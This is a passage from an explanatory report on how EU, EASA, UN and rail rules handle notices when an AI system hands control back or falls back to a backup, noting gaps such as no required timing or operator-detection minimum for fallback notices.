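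People who write requirements seem to give less attention to how control returns than to how a mode change is announced. Of the 361 requirements that Mavridou and colleagues collected from 14 sources, ten concerned notices of mode changes and four concerned restarting. These counts depend on which sources they chose, and requirements in other categories may also affect how control returns.

### What current rules require

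Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024), on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, and interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state. Article 15, which covers robustness, requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Backup or fail-safe plans may be part of the solution, but the article doesn't require one in every case.

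Amendments in 2026 postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as safety components in road traffic management and electricity supply. For AI built into products covered by certain other safety laws, the start moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Even then, the two articles will not apply directly to most AI in cars, trains and aircraft. The Act leaves these systems to each industry's own laws, but requires the European Commission to take the Act's standards into account when writing new rules under those laws. The rules for the systems most like those in the accident records will therefore come mainly from transport regulators.

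A 2024 concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. One of its objectives is that users should be told about unsafe operating conditions in time to take corrective action. The paper is non-binding guidance. In November 2025, EASA proposed more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI as a step towards formal rules.

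Self-driving cars may soon come under broader rules than Regulation 157. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave participating countries six months to object to one of these regulations, which will take effect unless more than a fifth of the countries object.

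AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a company that sells vehicle security products, states that a car must verify that its fallback user is ready before handing over control, to prevent mode confusion. According to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the new regulations rely more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring cars in service than on strict tests with pass marks. This lets manufacturers adapt their notices to different vehicles, but it also makes the result depend on how closely regulators question each safety case.

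Regulation 157 is much more exact about timing and signals, and it requires the car to record when and why it made each takeover request. But it requires a failure signal only when the failure affects the system's ability to meet the regulation's requirements. If a less accurate program took over part of the driving and the car still met the requirements, the driver might see no change. The AI Act's two articles don't specify when a provider must announce that a backup has replaced the AI, or how much detail the notice must give. On the railways, ERA leaves suppliers and train operators to decide the procedure after automatic train operation fails.

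None of these rules sets a minimum share of operators who must notice a fallback or name the function it removes. An air traffic service could set its own minimum, for example by requiring 19 out of 20 controllers in a busy simulator session to name the missing function within 30 seconds of the change, and testing them again after the AI returns.
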